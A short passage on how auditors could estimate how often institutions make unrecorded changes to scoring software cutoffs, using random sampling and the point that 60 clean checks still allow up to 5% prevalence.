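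To estimate how common unrecorded changes are, auditors would have to choose institutions at random. They could compare the cutoff in each institution's software with the last approved one, then check whether the score's version, the flag rate and the error rates had changed since the approval. The sample would need to be fairly large, because even if auditors checked 60 institutions and found no unrecorded change, as many as 5% of all institutions could still have one.
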